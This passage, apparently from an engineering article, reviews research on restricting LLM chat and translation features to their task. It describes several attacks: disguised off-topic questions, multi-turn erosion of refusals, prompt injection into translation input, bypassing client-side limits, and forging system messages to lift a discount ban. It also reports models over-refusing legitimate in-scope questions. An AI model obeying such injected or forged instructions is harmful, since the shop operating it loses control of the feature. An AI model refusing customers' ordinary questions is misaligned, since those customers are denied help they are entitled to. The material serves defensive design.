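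Results in other languages look better than they are. All twelve open models refused more disguised questions in Hindi than in English, and Qwen-3 (235B) went from 29% to 62%. But all twelve also accepted fewer in-scope questions in Hindi. Mistral (24B) refused 97% of the disguised questions and more than half of the proper ones. A shop that tunes its prompt in English could end up with a chat that is much less helpful to customers who write in Hindi. (The refusal rates are a safer guide here than the scores, because several of the printed Chinese and Hindi scores don't follow from the formula.)

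Once a model has answered one off-task question, it is more likely to answer another. In another test, using a human resources assistant, Lei and colleagues began each conversation with a disguised question that the model was likely to answer, then asked a second question. Refusal of disguised questions fell from 69% to 3% for Llama-3.3 (70B), from 93% to 29% for Mistral (24B), and from 95% to 70% for Qwen-3 (30B). The models refused plain questions more often, although Llama's refusal rate for these still dropped from nearly 100% to 53%. The application sends earlier replies back with each new message, so the model is continuing a text in which the assistant has already answered an exam question.

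Llama's starting refusal rate for disguised questions was 69% with the human resources prompt, but it averaged 4% across all 21 assistants. The same model can evidently refuse often in one job and rarely in another, so a shop can't rely on a general score for the model it rents.

### Which parts of the prompt matter

Lei and colleagues also split their system prompts into eight parts and added them one at a time for five open models. Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 18% of plain out-of-scope questions with the opening description alone, 33% with four parts, 73% with five, 85% with six, and 71% with all eight. In the published samples, the third and fourth parts list the allowed and forbidden tasks, the fifth contains the rules against manipulation, and the sixth is the fixed reply. The rules against manipulation therefore produced by far the biggest gain for Llama. The list of forbidden tasks and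 the fixed reply each helped much less, and the list of allowed tasks made almost no difference. But the researchers added the parts in only one order, so the lists may have helped the later parts to work.

Mistral (24B) is an exception to their claim that longer prompts have little effect on in-scope questions. As its refusal of disguised questions rose from 7% to 77%, its acceptance of in-scope ones fell from 91% to 72%. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which studies harmful requests rather than out-of-scope ones, distinguishes between making a model readier to refuse anything (response bias) and making it better at telling which requests to refuse (discriminability). Mistral's results look largely like response bias.

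Rewording a restriction may achieve less than adding new instructions. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave tool-using AI agents the same restriction either as a casual message or as a formal brief with numbered rules. Across eight models, the violation rate differed by 0.4 percentage points between the two styles, but by more than 50 points between models. These agents were under pressure to reach a goal, which a shop's chat assistant usually isn't. Still, the result suggests that a developer would gain more from trying another model than from rewording the restriction.

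The most effective prompt measure in OffTopicEval is an instruction added after the user's question, so the model reads it last. One version, P-ground, tells the model to disregard the text above and return to the system prompt. The other, Q-ground, tells it to first restate the question in its shortest form, which should remove the wording that disguises it. Both versions also require the model to say yes or no to answering before it does anything else. This step may account for part of the effect, but OffTopicEval didn't test it separately.

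P-ground had very different effects on different models.

| Model and language | In-scope accepted, before and after | Disguised refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B), English | 99.6% → 98.3% | 4.2% → 85.4% |
| GPT-5, English | 99.1% → 98.2% | 63.4% → 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, English | 96.7% → 56.6% | 37.3% → 93.8% |
| Gemma-3 (27B), English | 73.7% → 37.1% | 18.2% → 69.3% |
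| Mistral (24B), Hindi | 66.6% → 18.6% | 94.7% → 99.7% |

For Llama, a few extra words did more than most of the training methods described below, with almost no downside. With P-ground, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite began refusing more than two in five in-scope questions, and its overall score dropped by 8 points. Lei and colleagues nevertheless say the additions strengthen refusal "without materially compromising helpfulness", and they write that P-ground raised Flash-Lite's score to 83.57. Their table shows that Q-ground did this, and that it also raised GPT-5's score to 92.17. Q-ground caused fewer wrong refusals in Flash-Lite than P-ground did, but acceptance of in-scope questions still fell to 82%. A developer who copied either addition without testing it on ordinary customer questions could do more harm than good.

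### Training a model for one scope

A company that can train its model has more options. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), Yunis, Huo and colleagues compared several of these options at IBM Research. They chose some tasks for a model to accept, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and others for it to refuse. They usually trained on 2,048 examples of each kind. Then they tested the model on the tasks it should accept, on the kinds of request it had been trained to refuse, and on kinds it had never seen in training.

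In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, which are the dataset's correct answers for accepted tasks and "I cannot answer that" for everything else.

Preference training uses pairs of replies and makes the model more likely to give the better one. The better reply is the correct answer when the input is a film review, and the refusal when it is a request to summarise a news article. Yunis and colleagues used a common variant called direct preference optimisation.

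A probe doesn't change the language model. As the model processes a request, each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists within each layer and trained a small separate network to decide from the averages whether to accept the request. This resembles a guardrail classifier, except that it takes the model's internal state as input instead of the text.

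Circuit Breakers is a method that other researchers developed to stop dangerous answers. It also works on the internal lists of numbers, but it changes them. Let *h*₀(*x*) be the original model's representation of a request *x* at certain layers, and *h*(*x*) that of the model in training. For requests to accept, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

*L*ₐ = ‖*h*₀(*x*) − *h*(*x*)‖²,

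which is small when the new representation stays close to the old. For requests to refuse, it is

*L*ᵣ = max(0, cos(*h*₀(*x*), *h*(*x*))).

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns the new representation away from the one that would have led to a useful answer. The total loss is α(*t*)*L*ₐ + β(*t*)*L*ᵣ, where the weights α and β change during training.

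When Yunis and colleagues asked a model trained this way for a letter to a younger self, it repeated "words" and "TV" over and over instead of politely declining. A shop would need software to catch such output and show the customer a proper message.

The paper gives exact rejection rates for one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, in two settings. In the first, the model was supposed to accept six kinds of text task, including summaries and dialogue. Its training examples of refusal were all maths problems and descriptions of small programs to work through. The second setting swapped the two groups.

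| Method | Own text tasks refused | Maths and programs refused | New kinds refused | New kinds refused, reversed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% | 78% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% | 93% |

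The prompt in the first row was only two sentences long, one naming the permitted tasks and the other giving the fixed reply. The other methods used it too. Mistral released this model in 2023. The study's other models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest had 8 billion parameters. These rates are out of date, and a prompt alone does much better with the best models in OffTopicEval. The differences between the methods are more likely to still hold.

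### Why the refused examples must vary

In that table, the model refused almost all maths and programming requests after supervised fine-tuning, but only 28% of new kinds of request, fewer than with the prompt alone. The rules "refuse sums" and "refuse everything except text tasks" lead to the same replies during training, so nothing in the examples favours the broader rule.

When Yunis and colleagues added more kinds of refused request without changing the total number of examples, supervised fine-tuning improved greatly and became the best method overall. Circuit Breakers was better when there was little variety. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked with as few as 128. For the shoe shop, a hundred refused requests that include recipes, code, homework, poems and tax questions should therefore be more useful than two thousand requests for recipes.

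The researchers also tested requests close to the permitted task, by trying to limit a model to news summaries so that it would refuse other summaries. All the trained methods did well when their examples of refusal included these neighbouring tasks, but only Circuit Breakers and the probe did well without them. For the shoe shop, this would mean training on both the complaint to the courier and the one to the landlord, each with the reply that the shop wants.

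None of the methods came close to stopping determined users. Yunis and colleagues tried seven kinds of attack, including a competing system prompt and a second model that kept rewriting the request. Supervised fine-tuning resisted the attacks poorly. Circuit Breakers and the probe did better, though the probe also tended to refuse proper requests. The researchers found that supervised fine-tuning and preference training mainly changed how the model represented the end of its input, while Circuit Breakers changed the representation throughout. The broader change leaves an attacker fewer ways to get around the training, which may explain why Circuit Breakers did better.

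*CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, presents a dataset for training models to stay on topic. It has 1,080 conversations, each with a detailed system prompt, in nine fields such as health, travel and taxes. A language model wrote the conversations and then five off-topic remarks for each one, and the training data pairs each remark with a fixed refusal. The researchers kept banking out of the training data and used it for the test.

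NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter model deflected 23% of the machine-written remarks in the banking conversations before this training and 99% after it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, with only the system prompt, deflected 74%. Two experts then wrote 100 harder remarks by hand. GPT-4 Turbo deflected 53% of these and the trained model 75%. Another version, trained on data from a different language model, deflected 95%, but about one in five of its refusals was a mistake.

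The human-written remarks were subtler than the machine-written ones. Two-thirds of the machine-written remarks strayed from the permitted subject altogether, compared with a third of the human ones. Sreedhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot that has just booked someone a flight to Miami. A request for a good book is an abrupt change of subject and easy to spot, but a question about the best beaches near Miami follows naturally from the booking. A travel company might be happy for its chatbot to answer the beach question, so whether some of the responses to subtle remarks count as failures is a matter of opinion. The test, with 100 remarks in a single field, is also too small to support firm conclusions.

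More recent attempts at the same kind of training have had mixed results. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 2,000 questions for ten assistants and made both worse. Qwen-3 (4B) went from refusing 60% of plain out-of-scope questions to 3%, and its score fell from 50.92 to 8.89. One possible cause is that they collected the answers to in-scope questions from the model without a system prompt, which may have taught it to answer as if it had none. *Steering to Say No* (2026) tested models that also take images. Fine-tuning on 200 examples produced refusal rates from 7.5% to 100%, depending on the model and the subject.

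*Steering to Say No* recommends activation steering instead. This method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds a fixed list of numbers to its internal representation each time it runs, which pushes it towards refusing out-of-scope questions. It beat fine-tuning in 41 of 48 comparisons. Lei and colleagues also tried a form of steering on three small models and two assistants, and it raised the score by 3 to 17 points. They say in their introduction that it brings little benefit, which seems too harsh for gains near 17 points. However, the developer has to search for the right layer and strength for each model and task, and steering too strongly makes the model refuse in-scope questions too.

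### A model that never learned to follow instructions

All these methods start with a general-purpose model and try to restrict it to one task. *Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023) proposed starting instead with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. The idea is that such a model can't yet follow instructions. The developer trains it on inputs and outputs for a single task. For a translation box, these would be sentences and their translations, with no instructions. The model should then treat "Write me a poem about Lisbon" as one more sentence to translate.

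In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) tested whether training a model on a single task keeps it to that task. They used the Jatmo method to train three small base models on 1,500 examples of summarising customer reviews of beauty products, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general-purpose model, on the same examples for comparison. An automated tool then combined reviews with instructions to do something else, such as give the current date, in 72 variants for each of two goals. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed these instructions in every attempt, while the three Jatmo models followed them in 10%, 11% and 25% of attempts.

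That is a large improvement, but the rate isn't zero, because ordinary web text is full of questions with answers and tutorials with steps. Suri and McCrae found that programming-related words could make a model write code instead of a summary. This is awkward for a defence meant to stop people from getting free code, although the code the model wrote was irrelevant.

The paper also concludes that better models are easier to hijack, since GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote by far the best summaries and was the most vulnerable. The evidence is weak. The paper measured quality by overlap with reference summaries written by GPT-3.5, which favored GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the three Jatmo models, the one with the best summaries was also the easiest to hijack, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

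Jatmo loses most of the convenience of a general-purpose model, because the developer needs a separate model for each task and new training data if the task changes. Such a model may suit a translation box, but it would be useless in the shoe shop's chat because it can't follow users' requests.

Later defences keep the general-purpose model and train it to ignore instructions in one part of its input. AIhub's *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries StruQ and preference optimization SecAlign* (2025) describes two that use reserved special tokens to separate the developer's prompt from untrusted data. Like ASIDE, they suit a feature that treats all its input as data to process.

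### What a company needs in order to train

Circuit Breakers, probes and activation steering all require access to the model's internals. A company that uses GPT-5 or Claude through an API can only send and receive text, so to use these methods it would have to switch to an open model and run it, or pay someone else to run it. Some providers offer fine-tuning as a service, as OpenAI did for the GPT-3.5 Turbo model in Suri and McCrae's test. Any company can write a system prompt, which is probably why so many embedded features rely on one.

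In tests by Yunis and colleagues, Circuit Breakers was also sensitive to training choices. Small changes in the number of training steps caused large swings in its results, and the best layers to train differed between models. They advise most developers to begin with supervised fine-tuning and a probe. The probe adds some computation to every request, and it worked poorly on the smallest models, which a company would choose to save money.

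Fine-tuning can also damage the provider's built-in protections. *Do as I do (safely)*, by Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, cites research in which further training on harmless examples made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. A shoe shop that trains its assistant to refuse recipes could therefore also make it more willing to explain how to make a weapon. The shop would have to test for that as well as for whether the assistant stays on topic.

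When the provider retires a model, the shop also loses the training it paid for and must train the next one. It can move a system prompt to a new model in minutes, but the differences between models in OffTopicEval suggest that the same prompt may keep the new model on task much better or much worse.

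## What do filters and restricted outputs add?

A check that runs outside the model keeps working when the shoe shop switches models. The shop can check each message before it reaches the model, or each reply before it reaches the shopper. It can also limit what the model may write, so that a shopper can't get a recipe even with a prompt that would otherwise work.

### Classifiers that read the message first

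A guardrail classifier is a separate model that labels text as allowed or not allowed. One early design, *LLMGuard* (Goyal, Hira and colleagues, 2024), used a list of banned subjects. It had a small classifier for each of politics, religion and sports, with an average accuracy of about 92%. If a classifier detected its subject in a message or reply, the user got an automated message instead. This approach works badly for a shoe shop, which would have to ban recipes, code, landlords and every other unrelated subject people might bring up.

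Chua and colleagues, most of them at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, avoided the list by giving their classifier both the system prompt and the user's message. The classifier learns to judge whether the message fits the prompt, so the same classifier should work for a shoe shop and a bank.

A feature that hasn't launched has no real user messages for training a detector, so the researchers used GPT-4o to generate them. It produced more than two million pairs of system prompts and messages, balanced between on-topic and off-topic, and the researchers used a small part of these. They trained two kinds of classifier. A bi-encoder turns the prompt and the message into separate lists of numbers and compares them. A cross-encoder reads the two as one text, so it can relate individual words in the message to individual words in the prompt. Both output a probability that the message is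 off topic, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the feature refuses. The agency has used the detector internally since September 2024, typically with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6.

The main test had 17,201 pairs. The last column below follows from the published precision, assuming exactly half of the messages were off topic.

| Method | Off-topic messages caught | On-topic messages wrongly flagged |
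|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | 1% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini as a classifier, untrained | 99% | 5% |
| GPT-4o with instructions only | 97% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini with instructions only | 91% | 16% |
| Similarity of prompt and message, untrained | 42% | 1% |

GPT-4o caught nearly everything with instructions alone, so the main benefit of the trained classifiers was fewer false alarms. They also take only about 0.03 seconds per message on an older graphics card.

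The 99% is probably too optimistic. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test messages. The classifiers did almost as well on messages from other language models, but less well on three existing collections of harmful requests, which Chua and colleagues paired with random narrow system prompts. Nearly all such requests are off topic for a narrow assistant. The cross-encoder caught between 74% and 83% of these requests, and the bi-encoder between 86% and 99%. The work also deals mainly with English and single messages. A shopper who has been discussing boots may write only "And in blue?", and a classifier can't tell whether that is on topic without the rest of the conversation.

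Newer detectors often use a language model for the check. In OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, a developer describes the scope in plain words, such as support for an online shop covering orders, returns, shipping and products. A model such as GPT-5 compares the user's message with this description and returns a confidence score. The example settings block the message at 0.7. NVIDIA's eight-billion-parameter topic-control model checks the input alongside a separate model for harmful content. Other guard models apply a policy written by the developer. They include OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which *PAM* (2025) describes, and a smaller NVIDIA model that, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), was trained partly on the topic-following conversations of Sreedhar and colleagues.

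Those conversations seem to help a little. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), adding them to a guard model's safety training raised its average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the share of harmful content caught) from 0.871 to 0.893 on two benchmarks with custom policies. Nearly all the gain came from one of the two. Both benchmarks score harmful content, so they are weak evidence about requests for recipes. The conversations are synthetic, so the newer detectors still depend partly on invented users. Published error rates on ordinary support traffic, which a shop would need in order to choose, are hard to find.

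A careful check also takes time. *LPG* (2026) describes a trade-off between guards that reason through a long policy and guards that answer quickly, and proposes compressing the reasoning to get some of the benefits of each. A small shop could pay more for GPT-5 to inspect every message than for a small model to answer it.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) trains a gate only on in-scope requests, so developers don't have to predict what out-of-scope requests users might make. The gate relies on the model's internal representations, so it can't be used with most rented models. The paper warns that the gate could wrongly reject some groups of users or some topics more often than others, and recommends using it as one layer among several.

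A topic filter has trouble with messages that cover more than one topic. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider a furniture shop's support chatbot with a topic classifier in front of it. A user can ask a furniture question and an unrelated one in the same message, and the classifier must pass or block the whole message. If it passes the message, the model may answer both questions, but if it blocks the message, a customer with a real furniture question gets a refusal.

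Attackers who adapt to a published defence have usually got past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found this for defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. But most confirmed public cases involved plain requests, which filters handle best.

### Why an accurate filter stops so many customers

About half the messages in Chua and colleagues' test were off topic, and 500 of the 1,000 cases in the benchmark in OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* were positive. Both shares are far higher than a shop would see in its own traffic.

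Suppose a large shop's chat receives 100,000 messages a day and 2% of them are out of scope. A filter that detects 95% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest would catch 1,900 out-of-scope messages a day, miss 100, and wrongly flag 2,940 legitimate ones.

| | Messages | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 98,000 | 2,940 | 95,060 |

The filter stops more customers than freeloaders, and only 39% of the messages it stops are out of scope. If π is the share of messages that are out of scope, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false alarm rate, the share of stopped messages that deserved it is

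π*d* ÷ (π*d* + (1 − π)*a*).

With the other numbers unchanged, this share exceeds one half only if the false alarm rate is below about 1.9%. Even if the cross-encoder kept its 99% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate in practice, it would stop 980 customers along with 1,980 out-of-scope messages. Its precision would be 67%, compared with 99% on the balanced test.

The savings are small in comparison. At the made-up prices used earlier, answering a coding request costs 2.2 cents. If all 1,900 stopped messages were coding requests, the filter would save about $42 a day, or 1.4 cents for each customer it turned away. If refusing a customer's question loses the shop more than that on average, the shop would be better off paying to answer the coding requests. The filter would be worth more if out-of-scope answers could cause real harm, or if the requests were much longer.

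A second check on flagged messages would help avoid blocking legitimate ones. Chua and colleagues suggest running a fast classifier first and a more accurate one when the first is uncertain. If a second filter with the same error rates checked everything the first had stopped, and its mistakes were independent, 1,805 out-of-scope messages and only 88 legitimate ones would stay blocked. In practice the mistakes won't be independent, because some messages, such as a question about red wine on suede, are hard for any classifier to place.

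The shop can also make a false alarm less harmful. It could reply to a flagged message with a menu of common topics and a link to a human instead of refusing. That would annoy a customer with a lost parcel much less than being told that parcels are off topic.

### Checking the reply

A detection rate can be misleading on its own. In *Safe responses matter* (2026), which deals with harmful content in models that accept images as well as text, one guard caught every harmful request because it rejected all requests, including the safe ones. The paper's own guard also takes the likely output into account, and it kept the rates of missed harmful requests and rejected safe requests both below 10% on the main test.

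Checking the output is also attractive for embedded features because a Python program is recognizable however the user asked for it. In *Gandalf the Red* (2025), the test chatbot is only supposed to talk about wizards. One of its checks gives a model the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and blocks the reply if it isn't about wizards. The same model writes and checks the reply, so wording that gets an off-topic reply might also get it past the check.

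An output check runs after the shop has paid to generate the program, so it saves less on a single request than an input filter does. Freeloaders may still give up if they never receive anything.

An input filter helps little with the translation box, because a request for a poem may simply be text the user wants translated. If the model writes the poem instead of translating the request, the software can check for this by comparing the output with the source text.

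The simplest check is whether the output is in the language the visitor requested. If they asked for French and the output is in English, the model probably didn't translate the text as asked. But a model can also answer a question in French instead of translating it. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, gave translation systems questions with an instruction to answer them instead of translating them. Among general-purpose models, 46% of the outputs were answers according to a judge model, yet 73% of all outputs were in the target language. At least 19% of the outputs were therefore answers that would have passed a language check. The judge probably overcounted, however. For language models fine-tuned to translate, it labelled 26% of outputs as answers, although 95% of them still ended in a question mark, as the source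 text did. The results are also limited to models from 2024.

Length is nearly as easy to check. "Write me a poem about Lisbon" has 28 characters, and a French translation has about 31. A poem of 600 characters would be more than 20 times as long as the source, so even a generous limit would catch it. The limit needs some slack for very short texts, where one extra word can double the length.

If a visitor pastes "What is the capital of Peru?" and the model answers "La capitale du Pérou est Lima" instead of translating the question, the output still passes the checks on language and length. To catch this, the software has to compare meanings, usually with a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. BLASER 2.0-QE, the measure used in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused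 Preference Optimization* (2025), scores a source text and its translation from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent) without needing a correct translation for comparison. The developer rejects translations that score below a threshold.

Meaning scores work best when the output differs greatly from the source. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) studied text that language models add to commercial translations. Some outputs had almost nothing to do with the source, such as an apology for not translating a swear word, and they expected to detect these with close to 85% accuracy. A poem in place of a translation would belong in this group. Meaning scores can't reliably detect small, plausible additions, such as when one model added "North Korea's" to a Dutch sentence whose source had only "its".

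Vasileva and Sim therefore also tried matching each word of the translation to a word in the source and flagging any run of two or three words without a match. This looks promising for outputs like those of Google Translate in February 2026, where an answer followed the translation, because none of the answer's words would have a match. But the method can wrongly flag a good translator's additions, such as a spelled-out acronym. It also ignores single unmatched words, so it could miss the French sentence about Peru, where "Lima" may be the only word without a match. A much cruder test from Miceli-Barone and Sun would catch that sentence, since the source ends in a question mark and the output doesn't.

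All of this gets harder in languages with little training data. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) warns that a system translating Sinhala into English can write a fluent sentence that largely ignores the source, and that the model's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in such cases. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) uses separate checks for the wrong language, untranslated text and repetition. Separate checks seem sensible for a product too, because each one fails in different cases.

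In a support chat, the passages and order data that the shop's software retrieved can serve as the source text. A check can test whether they support the reply. A pasta recipe would fail because nothing in the returns policy supports it, and so would an invented discount. The Air Canada chatbot's statement about bereavement fares would also have failed, provided the software had retrieved the correct policy.

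Some companies already measure hallucination on real conversations. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a benchmark of 500 conversations from a working support service. Its main safety measure is the share of answers flagged by a hallucination judge, which gives one verdict on each whole answer. That is enough for measuring quality, but a live check that worked this way would discard four correct sentences because of one unsupported one.

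The check can also be too strict. If a shopper asks whether white canvas shoes will survive a festival, a helpful answer relies on general knowledge that may not be in any of the shop's documents. If the shop allows such answers, it will also let through some that the check was meant to block, such as recipes for removing red wine stains.

### What streaming does to an output check

Most chat products stream replies, showing the text while the model is still writing it. This makes the product feel much faster. In a small comparison of 20 requests to GPT-4o in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, the first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it.

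An output check can only run on text the model has already generated, so if the shop streams the reply while checking it, the shopper may see the start of the recipe before the check stops it. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns of this and makes waiting for all checks the default. Removing the text from the page afterwards doesn't delete screenshots, and software that connects directly to the shop's server keeps every token it has received.

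A compromise is to hold back and check the response one piece at a time, as in the default mode described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. But NVIDIA's default piece is 200 tokens, about the length of a whole support answer, so holding back the first piece would lose most of the speed streaming was meant to provide. Smaller pieces would shorten the wait but give the check less text to assess.

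Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a guard to estimate how harmful a partial reply is likely to become. For each partial reply in the training data, they generated several possible continuations, scored how harmful each was, and taught the guard to predict the average score. On 813 harmful replies, their largest version stepped in on time for 92.6%, late for 2.5% and never for 4.9%. A comparable guard that waits for harmful text to appear stepped in on time for 89.9%, late for 2.2% and never for 7.9%. "On time" means by the end of the first harmful sentence, so the user could already have read most of that sentence. The guards in this comparison also wrongly flagged between 4.5% and 7.1% of harmless replies chosen to look suspicious.

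Those results concern harmful content. Off-topic replies may be easier to recognise early, since a program or a recipe usually has a distinctive first line. Other checks need the finished reply. The software can stop a translation as soon as it grows far too long, but it can't check whether the translation covers the whole source until the end. For a paragraph of text, the translation box can wait for the full translation before showing it.

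### Giving the model less to write

A filter is meant to catch bad text among everything a model might produce. Developers can instead build the feature so that most of the text the model could produce can't reach the user.

The model only chooses from a list in what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern. To use it, the shoe shop's developers list perhaps 20 things that shoppers want, such as the returns policy, the size guide or the status of an order, and prepare a reply or an action for each. The model reads the shopper's message and returns the name of one item. The shop's code checks that the name is on the list and then sends the reply that a person wrote. A shopper who asks for a marathon plan gets the size guide, or a message saying that the chat can't help.

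This resembles the chatbots that came before language models, but the developer no longer has to foresee how shoppers will phrase things. The drawback is that shoppers can get only the answers someone wrote in advance.

The restriction works even if the model ignores its instructions. With 20 possible replies, each reply carries at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information, and a letter of the alphabet takes 4.7, so a freeloader would need more than one request per letter to extract a program. The shop still pays for the model to read each message, but at the earlier prices a coding request would cost about 0.2 cents instead of 2.2.

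The model can still choose the wrong item. If one of the actions cancels an order, the shop's code has to check that the order belongs to the person asking. *CARE* (2026) describes a less serious mistake in a working customer service agent. When no order has been selected, the agent's rules allow it only to show a card asking the customer to pick an order. In one conversation, the customer said the agent had the wrong order. The agent acknowledged this in text but then showed a card with the same order, and the conversation ended with a transfer to a human.

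Many tasks need more detail than a choice from a list can give. For these, the model can fill in a form, known as a structured output. Before each token is picked, software can enforce the form by removing every token that would break it. A form for the shoe shop might have these fields.

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Request | One of 20 listed items |
| Order number | Digits only, up to eight |
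| Shoe size | 35 to 48 |
| Reply language | One of six |
| Note to customer | Any text |

The open text field in the last row defeats the purpose of restricting the others. A developer might add it to make the chat sound friendlier, but it can hold a complete marathon plan and the form will still be valid. Any open text field that reaches the user has this problem, even one with a harmless name such as "reason" or "product". For a chatbot that passes on a patient's symptoms, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend a form with no open-ended text. For the shoe shop, "product" should be a choice from the catalogue. Limiting an open field to 30 characters would make it too short for a program, but it could still contain a rude remark.

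A text field can also cause problems when only another model reads it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a pattern called context minimisation, in which the model first turns the user's message into a database query. The software then removes the message, and the model writes its reply from the query and the results alone. If a shopper argues for a 40% discount, that argument is no longer in the model's input when it writes about prices. But if the first step produces a free-text summary instead of a query, the summary may still contain the argument.

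The shop can also let the model find text without writing any. The model returns the numbers of the relevant passages, and the software displays those passages word for word. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest this for a chatbot that answers questions from medicine leaflets, where an invented sentence could be illegal as well as dangerous. Everything the user reads then comes from the leaflet, but the user could still persuade the model to leave out a passage, such as a warning about side effects. The answers are also less direct. A shopper who asks whether she can return boots she bought 32 days ago gets the paragraph about the 30-day limit and has to work out the answer herself.

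### The shoe shop and the translation box

The shoe shop can combine these methods. Prewritten replies suit returns, deliveries and discounts, where a wrong answer could cost money. A model with more freedom, and a check on its replies, can handle questions such as whether some boots go with a navy suit.

This arrangement also reduces the number of legitimate messages the topic filter stops. Suppose written replies handle 80% of the 98,000 legitimate messages, and all the out-of-scope ones go on to the freer model. That model then receives 19,600 legitimate messages and 2,000 out-of-scope ones, so the out-of-scope share rises from 2% to about 9%. The same filter would still stop 1,900 out-of-scope messages, but it would stop only 588 legitimate ones instead of 2,940. The real number would probably be higher than 588, because the remaining messages are unusual and harder to classify.

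| Method | Shoe shop's chat | Translation box |
|---|---|---|
| Topic filter on the message | Useful if false alarms are cheap | Little use, since any subject is allowed |
| Check on the output | Compare with documents and order data | Compare with the source text |
| Written replies | Good for common requests | Only for a fixed phrasebook |
| Form with fixed fields | Good for sizes, products and order numbers | The translation is itself open text |
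| Existing passages only | Good for policies | Only for sentences someone has already translated |

The translation box can't use most of these measures. Visitors can paste any sentence, including a new one, and each needs its own translation. A site could offer prepared translations of "Where is the station?" and a few hundred other phrases, but then it couldn't translate anything else. Putting the translation in a form doesn't help either, because the field has to accept any text. The software also can't remove the visitor's words before the model writes, because the model has to translate them.

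That leaves output checks and the choice of model. In the test by Miceli-Barone and Sun, the judge counted 14% of outputs from commercial online translation services as answers, against 46% for general-purpose models. The travel site could use such a service as a backup whenever the main model's output fails a check. If a check wrongly flagged an ordinary sentence, the visitor would get a slightly stiffer translation instead of a refusal, so the site could set much stricter thresholds than the shoe shop.

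## What must the web application itself enforce?

The travel site's output checks protect it only if they run on its own server, because a visitor controls everything that runs in the browser, including the text box. When a shopper presses "send" in the shoe shop's chat, the page sends a request to an address on the shop's server. Anyone can find that address with the tools built into ordinary browsers, then write a short program that sends requests to it without opening the page. The server can't reliably tell the program's requests from the page's.

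MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the general mistake of having a server rely on the client (the browser or app) to protect it. It recommends repeating every client-side security check on the server. The client's check is still useful because it lets an honest user know immediately that a message is too long. And if a message that the page should have blocked reaches the server anyway, the operator knows that somebody may be bypassing the page.

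Developers of language model apps often make this mistake. In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) examined 181 Android apps by hand and got past at least one restriction in 127.

| Restriction | Apps that had it | Apps where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Payment or a limit on free queries | 115 | 95 |
| Limit on message length | 68 | 63 |
| Restriction to certain topics | 46 | 28 |
| Maximum reply length, sent by the app | 13 | 13 |
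| Full reply hidden until the user pays | 6 | 6 |

The 63 apps whose length limits failed enforced them only in the text box. The other five also checked the length on the server, and their limits held. The six apps that hid part of the reply had already sent all of it to the phone. Topic restrictions mostly failed because they relied on a system prompt, which the researchers could get the model to ignore. Ibrahim and colleagues skipped some apps with strong protection against tampering, so the failure rates may be too high for apps in general. But websites are usually easier to study than apps because a browser displays its own traffic.

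The worst version of this mistake is to put the API key in the page or app. Anyone who finds the key can use the company's account with the model provider directly, bypassing any limits on the company's server. Kaya and colleagues found a chatbot plugin that did this on more than 130 websites.

### Chatbots that accept the visitor's version of the conversation

Between messages, a chat application has to store the conversation. The 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied stored it on a server, with the model provider, or in the visitor's browser. Eight used the browser, which sent some or all of the conversation back with every new message. None of the eight checked whether the conversation sent back matched the one that had taken place.

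A visitor could therefore change the chatbot's earlier replies or add messages that nobody had sent. All eight plugins accepted invented messages under the assistant role, and seven also accepted them under the system role. If the shoe shop used one of these seven, a shopper could add a system message lifting the ban on discounts. The model would receive it with the same label as the shop's real instructions. Training in the instruction hierarchy would then help the shopper, because it teaches the model to prioritise system messages.

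Site owners had little chance of noticing, because the plugins' dashboards left out all system messages, real or forged, and kept showing the original greeting even if the visitor had replaced it.

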